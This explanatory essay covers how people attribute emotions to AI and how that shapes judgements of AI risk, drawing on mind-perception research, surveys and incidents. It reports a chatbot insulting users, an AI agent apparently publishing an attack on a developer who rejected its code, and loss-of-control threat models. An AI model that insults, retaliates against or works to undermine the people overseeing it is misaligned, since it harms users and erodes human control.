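# Anthropomorphic intuitions about AI emotions and how they shape judgements of AI risk

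## What it means to attribute emotions to an AI system

People often describe artificial intelligence (AI) systems in emotional terms, saying that a chatbot is friendly, a robot looks hostile or an assistant lost its temper. Psychologists call this anthropomorphism, the attribution of human characteristics, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. It affects how people judge AI risk because they draw conclusions from the emotional terms. An angry person may do harm, so a machine described as angry sounds as if it may do harm too. Whether that inference holds depends on what "angry" means when it describes a computer program, and it can mean several different things.

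In early January 2026, a user asked Yuanbao, a chatbot built into Tencent's messaging app WeChat, to debug and change some code. According to The Star's *It’s HAL out there* (2026), its replies included "Get lost" and "Can't you debug it yourself?", and one called a request "dumb". The user posted screenshots and a recording, and said that the chatbot had insulted them twice within two hours and that the prompts had contained nothing prohibited or sensitive. Some people on Chinese social media suspected that a human had typed the replies. Tencent apologised, said that its logs showed no sign of a human author, and attributed the episode to "a low-probability anomaly of the model's output". The newspaper drew a comparison with HAL 9000, the spacecraft computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The next month, according to TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao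 uses offensive language toward user* (2026), a man in Xi'an asked Yuanbao for a New Year picture and, after several rounds of changes, got an obscenity about his mother in place of the blessing.

### Four claims about one angry reply

Someone looking at the January screenshots might conclude any of the following:

1. Yuanbao shows anger.
2. Yuanbao has an internal state that works like anger.
3. Yuanbao feels anger.
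4. Yuanbao is dangerous.

In conversation these run together easily. They need different evidence, though, and none of them settles the next.

The claim that Yuanbao shows anger is about expressed emotion, which is emotion in words, voice or face, regardless of what, if anything, lies behind it. The screenshots are enough to establish that claim. Chatbots can go much further than Yuanbao did. Ta Nea's *Λίγα με το ChatGPT γιατί ξέρει ποιος είσαι και πού... μένεις* (2026) describes an experiment in which Vittorio Tantucci and Jonathan Culpeper of Lancaster University gave ChatGPT transcripts of real, filmed quarrels over parking spaces and had it take part turn by turn. Its lines grew more aggressive as the quarrels went on, eventually including personal insults and a threat to scratch the other driver's car. Dan McIntyre, who had worked on an earlier study of ChatGPT and impoliteness, doubted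 that it would produce such language outside those tightly specified conditions. His doubt seems fair, since the researchers had in effect given ChatGPT a role in a quarrel. The Yuanbao case is odder because, according to the user, nobody was quarrelling.

The claim about an internal state is harder to check, because it concerns the process that produced the words. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, the AI company Anthropic. They use the term "functional emotion" for a pattern of behaviour modelled on a human emotion and driven by an internal representation of that emotion. They found such representations, and changing their strength changed the model's behaviour. Two psychologists, Goldenberg and Gross (2026), think the term claims too much. In *Do Large Language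 Models Have Emotions?*, they point out that fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions and readies the body for action, and that these changes are part of the fear. They see no such reorganisation in Claude, only a learned representation of emotional concepts that affects the output as any other context would. Both sides accept that the representations influence behaviour, and much of the dispute is about how much has to happen before the word "emotion" applies. None of this work examined Yuanbao, and a screenshot cannot show whether its insult came from an anger-like state or from an error with nothing anger-like in it.

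Whether an AI system feels anything is a separate question. Sofroniew and colleagues state that functional emotions do not imply any subjective experience, and *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) explains that an internal feature can influence behaviour without producing an experience of anything. There is no agreed test for feeling in a machine, and some developers take precautions in case it exists. According to TechRadar's *Swearing at ChatGPT or Claude?*, Anthropic began in November 2026 to forbid "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its Claude models, having earlier explored whether future AI systems might have experiences that deserve moral consideration. The rule is at most a precaution, not evidence that Claude minds such treatment.

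How dangerous a system is depends on what it can do, what it tends to do, and what people have connected it to. Yuanbao's insults did enough harm for OECD's *Tencent Yuanbao AI Insults User Due to Model Malfunction* (2026) to list the case as an AI incident, but the chatbot could do little to its user beyond returning text. An AI agent, a system that takes actions by itself, can do more. Mossdorf reports in *WTF* that after the software developer Scott Shambaugh rejected one agent's code, the agent apparently published a blog post attacking him. A system that never writes an angry word can also be dangerous, for example if it gives someone the wrong dose of a medicine.

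*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) defines anthropomorphism as treating an AI system as if it had human-like capacities, "whether or not" its design or behaviour warrants this. In everyday use the word often implies a mistake, but the paper notes that not every psychological attribution to a machine need be wrong. A person who credits Claude with a functional emotion is anthropomorphising it and may be right, though they would need more evidence to credit it with a grudge as well.

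### How a language model comes to write like an angry person

Yuanbao, ChatGPT and Claude all run on large language models, programs that generate text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the two main stages in which developers make these models.

The first stage, pre-training, uses a vast quantity of text, most of it by human authors: books, news articles, computer code, arguments on web forums. The program gets the beginning of a document and predicts what comes next. An automatic procedure then adjusts its internal numbers, the parameters, to make the next prediction slightly better, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody writes rules about grammar or moods into the program. But good prediction depends on what shaped the text, including the moods of the people in it. Sofroniew and colleagues note that a frustrated customer phrases a reply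 differently from a satisfied one, so a program that represents frustration in some way will predict the reply better than one that doesn't.

Pre-training produces a "base model", which continues any document in a plausible way. If the document is a forum thread in which a tired programmer has just received the same question for the fourth time, a plausible continuation might well be "can't you debug it yourself?"

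To turn this model into a chatbot, developers lay out the document as a dialogue between a user and an assistant and have the model write the assistant's part. In the second stage, post-training, the model produces replies in such dialogues, and developers adjust its parameters again to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. According to Marks and colleagues, this stage mostly refines a character that the model could already play. The assistant character, which users know as Claude or ChatGPT, is therefore not the program that generates it. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter version of the same argument, compares the character to Hamlet, whose beliefs and goals we can sensibly discuss even though he is not real.

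The distinction between a model and the character it plays makes sentences like "the AI is angry" ambiguous. The anger may belong to the character rather than the model, just as Hamlet's anger belongs to Hamlet and not to the paper the play is printed on. A model can also represent an emotion that belongs to the user or to somebody in a story it is writing, rather than to the assistant character.

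It also helps explain why AI systems use emotional language that no one asked for. Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's post-training that directly rewards expressions of distress or joy. Google's Gemini models sometimes express extreme distress over difficult coding tasks, which does not appear to help with the code. Marks and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the model predicts what a human in the assistant's position would express. This would fit Yuanbao's outburst fairly well, but Tencent has not published enough detail to confirm it, and a random fault is still possible.

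Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their picture is. The underlying model might have acquired goals of its own, beyond producing plausible text, and the assistant's manner would then be a poor guide to those goals. Post-training has also been growing in scale, which could make later assistants less like the human characters they started from. Intuitions about people would then be less useful for predicting how those assistants behave.

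### Agency and experience

Psychology's usual account of what people attribute when they attribute a mind comes from Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007). *Dimensions of Mind Perception* examines whether mind perception, the judgement that something has mental capacities, runs along a single scale from no mind to full mind.

An online study asked people to compare 13 characters in pairs. The characters included a baby, a five-year-old girl, adult men and women, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a dog, a chimpanzee, a frog, a dead woman, God and a robot named Kismet, which was described to respondents as communicating through gaze, facial expression, posture and babble. Each survey asked one question about all 78 possible pairs, such as which of the two characters is more capable of feeling pain. Eighteen of the surveys concerned mental capacities and six concerned personal judgements, such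 as which character the respondent liked more. The researchers analysed 2,399 completed surveys.

They then looked for capacities whose ratings rose and fell together from one character to the next, and found two groups. They named the first experience, the capacity to feel such things as hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage and joy. The second was agency, the capacity to plan, decide and act, which also included self-control, morality, memory, communication and thought. God was rated high on agency and low on experience, and the baby was the reverse. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reports that the robot fell between the chimpanzee and the five-year-old on agency and was roughly level with the dead woman on experience.

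Rage is a form of experience, so someone who believes a chatbot feels angry is granting it the kind of mind that respondents were least willing to grant a robot. Believing that it could plan an attack means granting it agency, which respondents gave robots more freely. The two dimensions also correlated with different moral reactions. How much a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated mainly with its agency (0.82, where 1 is a perfect match) and only weakly with its experience (0.22). For how painful it would be to harm the character, the correlation was 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency.

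These figures cover only 13 characters and come from volunteers who were mostly white and Christian, with an average age of 30. The method ranks characters against one another, so it doesn't show how much mind people thought Kismet had in absolute terms. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, call the two-part conclusion premature because it may reflect how people tell different beings apart rather than how they think about mental life as such. Agency and experience have still become the standard terms in research on AI.

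Ladak and colleagues used it to update the robot result, asking 975 participants in the United States to give ratings on scales from 0 to 100. Participants rated the 14 AI systems low to moderate on agency and very low on experience, and they rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. Yet they held a self-driving Tesla about as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee. These ratings seem at odds with headlines about chatbots losing their temper. Presumably many people who would say that Yuanbao got angry would also deny that it can feel anything if a researcher asked them. Calling it angry may still affect what they expect it to do next.

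### Danger and perceived threat

The term "AI risk" covers a wide range of harms, including those to a single person who trusts one wrong answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 contributing experts, covers fabricated information, misleading advice and "automation bias", the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny. It also covers deliberate misuse, such as fraud and cyberattacks, and effects on whole societies, such as lost jobs.

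The most extreme risk is loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both systems that actively undermine control and people who passively hand it over. Experts differ on how close it is. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities. The Singapore document, from August 2026, cites evidence that today's systems already use limited abilities of this kind in certain scenarios. Two months later, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found the scenarios only weakly plausible, but enough so to justify continued monitoring.

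All of that concerns danger, meaning what AI systems do or could do. Perceived threat is how dangerous people say AI is when researchers ask them. Either can change without the other. News of Yuanbao's insults may have made some readers more afraid of AI without making Yuanbao any more capable, and a system that gets better at breaking into computers may not worry the public if its manner stays pleasant. An experiment in which people fear an angry robot more than a calm one shows how people react to the robots, but researchers would have to study the robots themselves to learn whether the angry one is more dangerous.

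Experiments on perceived threat usually compare the average answers of two groups. Researchers often express the difference as an effect size, *d*, by dividing it by the standard deviation (roughly how far a typical answer lies from the average). In an invented example, one group reads a calm chatbot reply and rates the threat from AI at 3.5 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7, while another group reads an angry reply and averages 4.1. If the standard deviation is 1.5 in both groups, *d* is 0.6 divided by 1.5, or 0.4. By convention, a *d* of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

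Ratings from two groups can overlap a lot even when *d* is fairly large. If ratings follow a bell curve and *d* is 0.4, a randomly chosen reader of the angry reply would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the calm one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. At a *d* of 0.8, the figure is about 71%. Effect size is also different from statistical significance, which concerns how easily chance alone could produce a gap that big. A study with enough participants can find a statistically significant difference that is too small to matter.

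## Why people see emotions in machines

Someone who reads an angry reply from a chatbot and then rates AI as more dangerous has gone through several steps. The reply contained a cue, something that resembled human behaviour, and the reader reacted as they would to a person, perhaps by feeling insulted. They may then have explained the reply by deciding that the chatbot was angry, and they may have corrected that explanation when they remembered that they were dealing with a machine. In practice the steps overlap, and people can stop at any of them. For example, someone can snap back at a chatbot without ever concluding that it has feelings.

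### The cue

Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel's *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944) showed that the movement of simple shapes can be enough to make people see living beings. In their short silent film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. Heider and Simmel asked 34 viewers to write down what happened. One described the film almost entirely in geometric terms. The others described living beings, mostly people. Freire and colleagues summarise these descriptions as a scene of pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. Heider and Simmel asked a second group what kind of person the large triangle was, and these viewers mostly described it as aggressive or bad-tempered. The second group's answers are weaker evidence because the question presented the triangle as a person, a suggestion the first group was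 not given.

The viewers had little but movement to go on, and the same movement can be interpreted in different ways. When two shapes cross the screen together, the one behind may be chasing the other or just following it. Heider and Simmel noticed that viewers chose an interpretation based on what they thought the shapes wanted, so if they already saw a triangle as a bully, they saw it as chasing. Once someone has applied an emotion word, it can affect how they interpret the next behaviour.

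It is less certain why people do this so readily. One evolutionary explanation, which Freire and colleagues trace to Stewart Guthrie and Justin Barrett, is that mistaking a predator for a wind-blown bush is far more dangerous than mistaking the bush for a predator. A tendency to see agents everywhere could therefore have been an advantage even if it was often wrong. This might explain why a moving shape seems alive, but it explains less well why the shape seems bad-tempered. Freire and colleagues also point to the demands of group living, in which people constantly have to work out what others want and feel.

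Language is a much richer cue than movement. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist with simple scripted replies, often turning the user's statement into a question. People still credited it with understanding, a tendency researchers now call the ELIZA effect. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, whose argument Freire and colleagues discuss, think the impression of understanding soon wears off with ELIZA but survives long conversations with a language model.

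Much of the difference comes from how well the replies fit. René Descartes held that a machine might utter certain words in response to certain stimuli, but could never arrange words to suit the endless variety of situations that people can handle. For more than three centuries this was true of the machines people met, so an apt reply to an unusual remark was good evidence that it came from a person. Language models now routinely produce such replies. Freire and colleagues call the resulting impression "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds.

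Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, sorted the human-like features of chatbot text into 17 types. They examined 2,000 ChatGPT replies from a public collection of conversations, along with replies to 100 prompts of their own. Some features involve first-person speech, such as "I think" or a statement about what the chatbot can do. Others involve emotional tone ("Glad you enjoyed it!"), sympathy or an apology. Direct questions about inner states often produced a disclaimer instead, such as "I don't have feelings or relationships the way humans do". Even this disclaimer is in the first person, so it still suggests a mind while denying that the mind has human feelings. The catalogue doesn't show how common these features are, because Karami and colleagues picked half of the 2,000 replies for containing words such as "I" and "you". The models also came from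 the older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations.

People may find adaptive behaviour more persuasive than emotional wording. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, put questions about AI consciousness to thousands of people in more than 70 countries. According to CIP's *People are starting to believe that AI is conscious*, 58.3% said that adaptive behaviour, such as a gradual change of tone or a spontaneous question, was convincing, while 36.5% said the same of statements of empathy. But these figures reflect what people think would persuade them, and CIP found that such stated preferences poorly predicted who actually attributes consciousness to AI.

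Competence can also lead people to see emotions in machines. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers which tasks an AI system could perform at human level without subjective experience, meaning the ability to perceive and feel from a point of view. Most of the public thought that an AI therapist, judge or author of complex books would need subjective experience. For each task on the list, fewer than half of the researchers thought so. Someone who believes that an AI therapist needs subjective experience to match a human, and who then gets good counselling from a chatbot, has reason, given that belief, to conclude that the chatbot feels something.

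### A social response without a belief

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University began repeating older psychology experiments with computers in roles that people had played. In one, a computer taught participants some facts, tested them and then assessed its own teaching. Participants who rated the computer on that same machine gave it kinder ratings than those who used a different computer or pencil and paper, much as people are kinder about a teacher to the teacher's face. In another experiment, participants applied gender stereotypes to computers with male and female voices. Nass and Youngme Moon brought these results together in *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000). The account is usually called "computers are social actors".

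Nass and Moon used "mindless" to mean that a few social cues, such as words, turn-taking or a human role, trigger a habit people learned with other people, without anyone considering whether it fits. The habit requires no belief about the computer. The participants were experienced computer users who denied that they would be polite to a machine. Sincerely believing that a computer has feelings is different, because the person would stand by that belief on reflection and could give the computer's feelings as a reason for being tactful, which the participants could not.

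People can respond to a machine as if it had emotions without believing that it does. The response is a habit triggered by cues such as a chatbot's apology, while the belief depends on what the person knows about computers. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months and surely knew that it was only a program, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. People can also separate the response from the belief knowingly. In CIP's survey, 27.6% said they would rely on effective emotional support from an AI even if they knew that it wasn't "genuine".

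People may not respond socially to every machine. Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023) and found that participants no longer treated a desktop computer as if it were a person. She suggests that people may respond this way only to technologies that are still new to them. Even when people do treat machines socially, there are limits. *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?* (Edwards and Edwards, 2022) cites a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment with a robot as the victim. Every participant was willing to give the robot the strongest electric shock, which many of Milgram's participants had refused to give a person.

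### Explaining behaviour with a mind

People can respond socially to a machine out of habit, without asking why it did what it did. When they do ask, they may explain its behavior in human terms. Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed in *On Seeing Human* (2007) that three factors affect how readily people do this: how easily knowledge about humans comes to mind, the wish to predict and control, and the wish for company.

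People find it easy to think about humans because they know from experience what being human is like. They have no such experience of being a language model, so they start from the human case, sometimes by imagining themselves in its place, and then adjust if they know better and make the effort. Epley and colleagues therefore expected people to anthropomorphize a thing more when it looks or acts human, and less when they have another way of understanding it. For AI, this implies that people should use more emotion words for a chatty assistant than for a spam filter, and that specialists should mean those words less literally than other people do.

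When Dreksler and colleagues asked how likely it was that AI systems already had subjective experience, the median answer was 5% among the public and 1% among AI researchers. The gap is small, but it fits the idea that people who understand how AI works are less likely to see a mind in it. Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming surveyed 300 people in the United States, and the University of Waterloo reports that those who used ChatGPT more were more likely to attribute consciousness to it. Frequent users see more of its humanlike cues, but may learn nothing about how it works. It is also possible that people who see a mind in ChatGPT enjoy it more and so use it more.

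Wanting to predict and control a machine can lead people to see a mind in it, because a mind is a convenient explanation for erratic behaviour. Someone who thinks "It's angry because I keep asking for changes" has a guess about what will happen next and what to do about it. Epley and colleagues expected people to anthropomorphise more when a system is unpredictable, or when they have a strong reason to want to understand it. Waytz and colleagues tested this in *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (2010) and found that people whose computers malfunctioned more often were more inclined to say that the computer seemed to have its own beliefs and desires. That finding is only a correlation, but in experiments people also saw more mind in gadgets described as unpredictable, and in a robot when the researchers paid them to predict its actions correctly.

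An outburst like Yuanbao's should have this effect, since an insult in the middle of a coding task has no obvious explanation for someone who doesn't know how language models work. But the factor can't explain every case, because people also call chatbots friendly when the chatbots have behaved exactly as expected.

People may also see minds in machines because they want company. Epley and colleagues found in *Creating Social Connection Through Inferential Reproduction* (2008) that lonelier people attributed more human-like mental states to gadgets, including an alarm clock on wheels that runs away from its owner. Jennifer Bartz, Kristina Tchalova and Can Fenerci found the same link in *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* (2016), and also that people anthropomorphised less after thinking about a close relationship. In their data, anxiety about relationships predicted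 anthropomorphism better than loneliness did.

It is less clear that lonely people see more mind in chatbots. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI for social or emotional purposes, and 38% agreed that they sometimes chat with it just to feel less alone. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) breaks down the same poll by respondents' sociability. Among the least sociable, 32% would greatly miss talking to AI about personal matters, compared with 19% of the most sociable. The least sociable were also more likely to say that AI seemed more reliable or supportive than their friends or family (27% against 13%).

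People can be attached to a chatbot without believing that it has a mind, though. One question asked whether AI ever seemed to want to keep the respondent talking, which comes closer to crediting it with an intention. The least and most sociable groups hardly differed, with 27% and 25% saying yes. Some of these respondents may have been thinking of the company behind the chatbot.

### Correcting the explanation, or failing to

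When people explain what somebody did, they tend to look to the person's character or opinions even if circumstances would explain it just as well. Psychologists call this correspondence bias. Edwards and Edwards tested whether it extends to robots. They showed 231 US adults a one-minute video of a speech for or against legalising medical marijuana, given by either a graduate assistant or Pepper, a humanoid robot programmed to deliver the same script. They told participants that the speaker had either chosen the position or been assigned it. Participants then guessed what the speaker truly believed, from 1 (opposes legalisation) to 7 (supports it).

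| Speaker and position | Average guess after speech for | Average guess after speech against | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, chosen | 5.72 | 3.81 | 1.91 |
| Human, assigned | 5.31 | 4.00 | 1.31 |
| Robot, chosen | 5.91 | 2.62 | 3.29 |
| Robot, assigned | 5.63 | 2.48 | 3.15 |

When the position was assigned, the gap was 1.31 points for the human and 3.15 for the robot, almost as large as when the robot had supposedly made its own choice. If participants had fully allowed for the assignment, the gap would have been close to zero, because they would have learned nothing about the speaker's opinion from the speech. Participants were also more confident in their guesses about the robot than about the human (4.95 against 4.42 out of 7), and knowing that somebody had assigned the position did not noticeably lower their confidence.

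The assignment did affect how much participants liked the robot. All of them supported legalisation, because Edwards and Edwards had excluded the few who didn't. On a seven-point scale of general impressions, the robot scored 3.91 when it chose to argue against legalisation and 4.71 when it was instructed to. Participants seem to have excused the robot for an unpopular speech it was told to give, while still assuming that the speech expressed its real attitude.

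Edwards and Edwards do not call this a mistake, even though people had written and programmed the robot's speech in every condition. A human speaker can have a private opinion that differs from the speech, but a programmed robot presumably can't, so participants may have taken the robot's "attitude" to be whatever its programming made it express. They would then have understood the robot's situation well enough and used the word in a different sense. The experiment did not ask participants what they meant by a robot's attitude, so it can't show whether they were mistaken.

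That charitable reading fits Pepper better than it fits a chatbot. A language model can write the speech for legalisation and then the speech against it, so neither helps much in predicting what it will write next. The same is true of the insults ChatGPT produced in Tantucci and Culpeper's parking quarrels, where the researchers had given it a role to play. People who see only a screenshot of such an insult don't know what instructions came before it. But even in the robot experiment, where participants knew about the assignment, that knowledge barely changed their guesses.

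Explaining how a machine works doesn't always keep people from seeing a mind in it. Edwards and Edwards cite a study in which participants were told clearly how a robot made its decisions and still attributed the results to the robot's thinking. Freire and colleagues warn that knowing a conversation partner is a computer may not stop people from responding as if it had a mind.

### How many people think AI has feelings

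Surveys give very different answers, mostly because they ask different questions. The most useful figures for tracking change come from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of US adults, which the Sentience Institute began in 2021. Sentience here means the capacity to have good or bad experiences. In 2021, 18% of respondents thought that sentient AI already existed. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports that 18.8% thought so in 2023 and another 39% were not sure. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that by the end of 2024, 17% said yes, 45% said no and 38% were not sure. The 2024 sample had 1,099 people, so a difference of a point or two means little. ChatGPT came out between the first two of these surveys, but the share who thought sentient AI existed stayed about the same.

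Only 29% of the 2024 respondents reported having had a conversation with a robot or AI, so many were judging systems they had never used. Pauketat and colleagues put the same questions to 1,510 people on Prolific, an online platform for recruiting research participants. In that group, 64% had had such a conversation, and only 11% thought that sentient AI existed. Experience with AI may not explain the low figure, because the Prolific group was also more educated, more liberal and less religious. Moreover, respondents who read or watched more about AI tended to perceive more mind in it.

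Most members of the public in Dreksler and colleagues' survey thought it very unlikely that current AI had subjective experience, but a minority thought it quite likely. The median estimate was 5%, and the minority's much higher estimates raised the average to 16%. A yes-or-no question would not have shown how much the estimates varied.

The press has reported much higher numbers. TechRadar's *Survey says most believe generative AI is conscious* reports that 67% of Colombatto and Fleming's participants believed that ChatGPT could reason, feel and be aware of its existence "in some way". That figure includes everyone who rated ChatGPT's capacity for experience above 1 on a scale from 1 to 100, so it could include people who thought consciousness in ChatGPT extremely unlikely but not quite impossible.

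In CIP's international survey, 36.3% of respondents had at some time felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. The question combines two experiences, and feeling understood is closer to the social response that Nass and Moon described than to a belief that a machine is conscious. Answers to another question varied widely by region, which is a reason not to generalise from American figures. Between 93% and 100% of respondents in Arabic-speaking regions agreed that AI would always be a "well-oiled machine" to them and that they did not believe in its consciousness, compared with only 19% to 22% in Southern Europe.

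The May 2026 poll by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center is more recent, but it covers only people who already use AI for social or emotional purposes, about 27% of US adult internet users. Of these, 43% agreed that AI understands them as a person and 36% that AI cares about their well-being. Those who agreed that AI cares make up about one in ten US adult internet users, not counting people who believe this but don't use AI in this way. Some of them may mean only that its replies are considerate, but others may mean that it wishes them well, which would give them reason to expect it to look after their interests.

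## What anger, hostility and trust lead people to expect

Someone who thinks that a chatbot cares about them will probably expect it to warn them about a bad decision without being asked. The words "cares", "angry" and "hostile" describe a chatbot as it is now, but people use them mostly to predict what it will do. Anyone who applies these words to an AI system adopts a set of predictions that people developed by dealing with one another, and some of those predictions can be right while others are wrong.

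### What "angry" predicts about a person

Many psychologists explain emotions by appraisal, a person's quick and largely unconscious judgement of what an event means for them. When a train is cancelled, one passenger may feel angry and another relieved, depending on whether they wanted to travel. Frijda, Ridderinkhof and Rietveld (2014) write in *Impulsive action* that appraisal produces "action readiness", in which the person is set to change their relation to the event in a particular way, such as by getting away from it or moving against it. Different movements can serve the same aim. An angry person may kick, shout insults or turn their back, since any of these can hurt or intimidate an opponent. Frijda and colleagues add that an emotion arises only if the event affects something the person cares about.

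A listener can infer from an emotion word something about what came before and what may come next. *Relations among emotion, appraisal, and emotional action readiness* describes two studies in which people recalled 32 emotional states, and the names of those states were associated with distinct patterns of appraisal and action readiness.

*Functions of Anger in the Emotion System* (Roseman, 2018) describes the typical pattern of anger. An angry person thinks that somebody else has blocked a goal or done them undeserved harm, and that they may be able to do something about it. They lower their brows and speak louder and faster. They feel ready to attack and want to hurt the other person or make them behave differently. Roseman thinks the main function of anger is to change the other person's behaviour, and that hurting them is often a means to that end. This helps explain anger within families.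 In a 1982 survey by James Averill, friends and loved ones were the targets of anger in 54% of cases, and in a later study of married people, only 7% of angry incidents involved an urge to injure the partner physically.

These links are only probable. In Averill's survey, 93% of respondents had felt like acting aggressively when angry and 83% had done so, but more had felt like attacking with words (82%) than with physical force (40%). Predicting anger from its cause is even less reliable. Roseman cites a study by Eddie Tong in which people who judged an event unfair felt anger 21% of the time, rising to 39% when they also found it unpleasant and held others responsible. So even among people, it is hard to predict anger from unfair treatment or violence from anger.

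People also expect anger to pass. Verduyn and Lavrijsen (2014), in *Which emotions last longest and why*, asked 233 high school students to recall recent emotions and say how long each one lasted. Students who counted an emotion as over once they had fully recovered gave a median of 2 hours for anger, while those who counted it as over the first time it stopped gave a median of 24 hours. The first figure should be at least as large as the second, because nobody can recover fully before the feeling first stops. But the two figures come from different students and each rests on only a few dozen memories, so they support only a rough estimate of hours, or perhaps a day. The study's clearer finding is that longer-lasting emotions tended to concern important events and that people kept going over them in their minds.

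An apology seems to remove an insulted person's urge to attack but leave them just as upset. In *Apology Isn't Good Enough*, Kubo, Okanoya and Kawai (2012) had 48 students write short essays and gave each of them an insulting handwritten comment, supposedly from another student. For half of them, the comment ended with a sentence apologising for being so critical. On a questionnaire with items such as "I feel like hitting someone", average scores rose from 1.1 to 1.6 without the apology and stayed at 1.1 with it. But negative feelings rose by the same amount in both groups, and none of the students said that the apology had soothed them.

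Other experiments also suggest that apologies reduce the urge to punish. In *The strength of a remorseful heart*, victims chose milder punishments for an opponent who apologised, even though the opponent had harmed them on purpose. *Experimental evidence that apologies promote forgiveness by communicating relationship value* suggests that apologies work by showing victims that the relationship is valuable. Apologies increased forgiveness more when victims had little other reason to value the offender.

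### How hostility differs

Frijda and colleagues use "hostility" for a readiness that goes with anger and may last only minutes. People who call an AI system hostile usually mean that it has a lasting wish to do harm. The nearest emotion psychologists have studied is hate, which *Why We Hate* (Fischer, Halperin and colleagues, 2018) compares with anger.

An angry person objects to something the target did, and both wants the target to change and thinks they can. Someone who hates believes the target is malicious by nature and wants to be rid of them, so an apology or a period of good behaviour does little to reduce hate. Hate can also outlast its cause by years. Fischer and colleagues quote a young Kosovar Albanian woman who still hated Serbians ten years after paramilitaries drove her family from their home. Among Verduyn and Lavrijsen's students, the median time to recover fully from hatred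 was 60 hours, compared with 2 hours for anger. But even hate does not reliably predict violence, since a person who hates a parent may cut off all contact instead.

If an AI system is angry, it makes sense to find out what provoked it, apologise or wait, but none of that will help if it is hostile, and a hostile system may also harm people who never provoked it. A single outburst like Yuanbao's could at most suggest something like anger. Hostility would have to show up across many situations, including ones where nobody had been rude. Correspondence bias makes it easy to infer hostility without checking those other situations.

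### Trust and reliance

Most later philosophy of trust starts from Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which separates trust from reliance. For Baier, trust is dependence on another person's goodwill. People who trust somebody give that person an opportunity to harm them and expect that the person won't take it. People can also rely on others without trusting them. If somebody has poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop, customers may have no choice but to keep shopping there, and they can rely on new security guards to frighten off poisoners, but they no longer trust the people around them.

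Trust can end in betrayal because it involves depending on someone's goodwill. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had overslept, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed, because they had never depended on his goodwill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives the similar example of an alarm clock that breaks.

Trust requires more than goodwill. People who trust someone with a task usually leave them some discretion, and Baier imagines a babysitter who uses it to paint the nursery purple. He means well, but he is an untrustworthy babysitter because he has taken on more than the parents entrusted to him. An AI agent could fail in the same way if a customer asked it only to pay a bill and it reorganised their finances.

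Later philosophers doubted that goodwill is what distinguishes trust from reliance. Richard Holton pointed out that a confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. In Holton's view, trusting someone means treating them as a responsible person and being ready to feel betrayed by them. Katherine Hawley left motives out of her account. She argued that trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and that they will. Her account also explains distrust better, because people distrust the careless as well as the malicious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds little consensus beyond the idea that trust is reliance plus something else.

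### Whether people can trust an AI system

Ferrario (2025) called it "somewhat disheartening" that scholars were still arguing over whether people can trust AI or only rely on it. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) supports the second view, noting that a patient who trusts a doctor expects the doctor to be moved by the patient's reliance on them. On this view, an AI system has no goodwill towards the patient and no motive to act in the patient's interests, so it is the wrong kind of thing to trust, however accurate it is. In a paper summarised in Pedeferri's *In AI We Trust* (2021), Mark Ryan also denies that AI has the capacity to be trusted.

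*The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) presents Ryan's argument that predicting someone's behaviour from their record is just reliance, not trust. Ryan gives the example of a sexist boss who has always treated his female employees well. If past behaviour were all that counted, they could trust him, but they would hardly do so if they knew that he treated them well for reasons they would find repellent. Despite his good record, his motives mean that they can expect him to go on treating them well only while it suits him.

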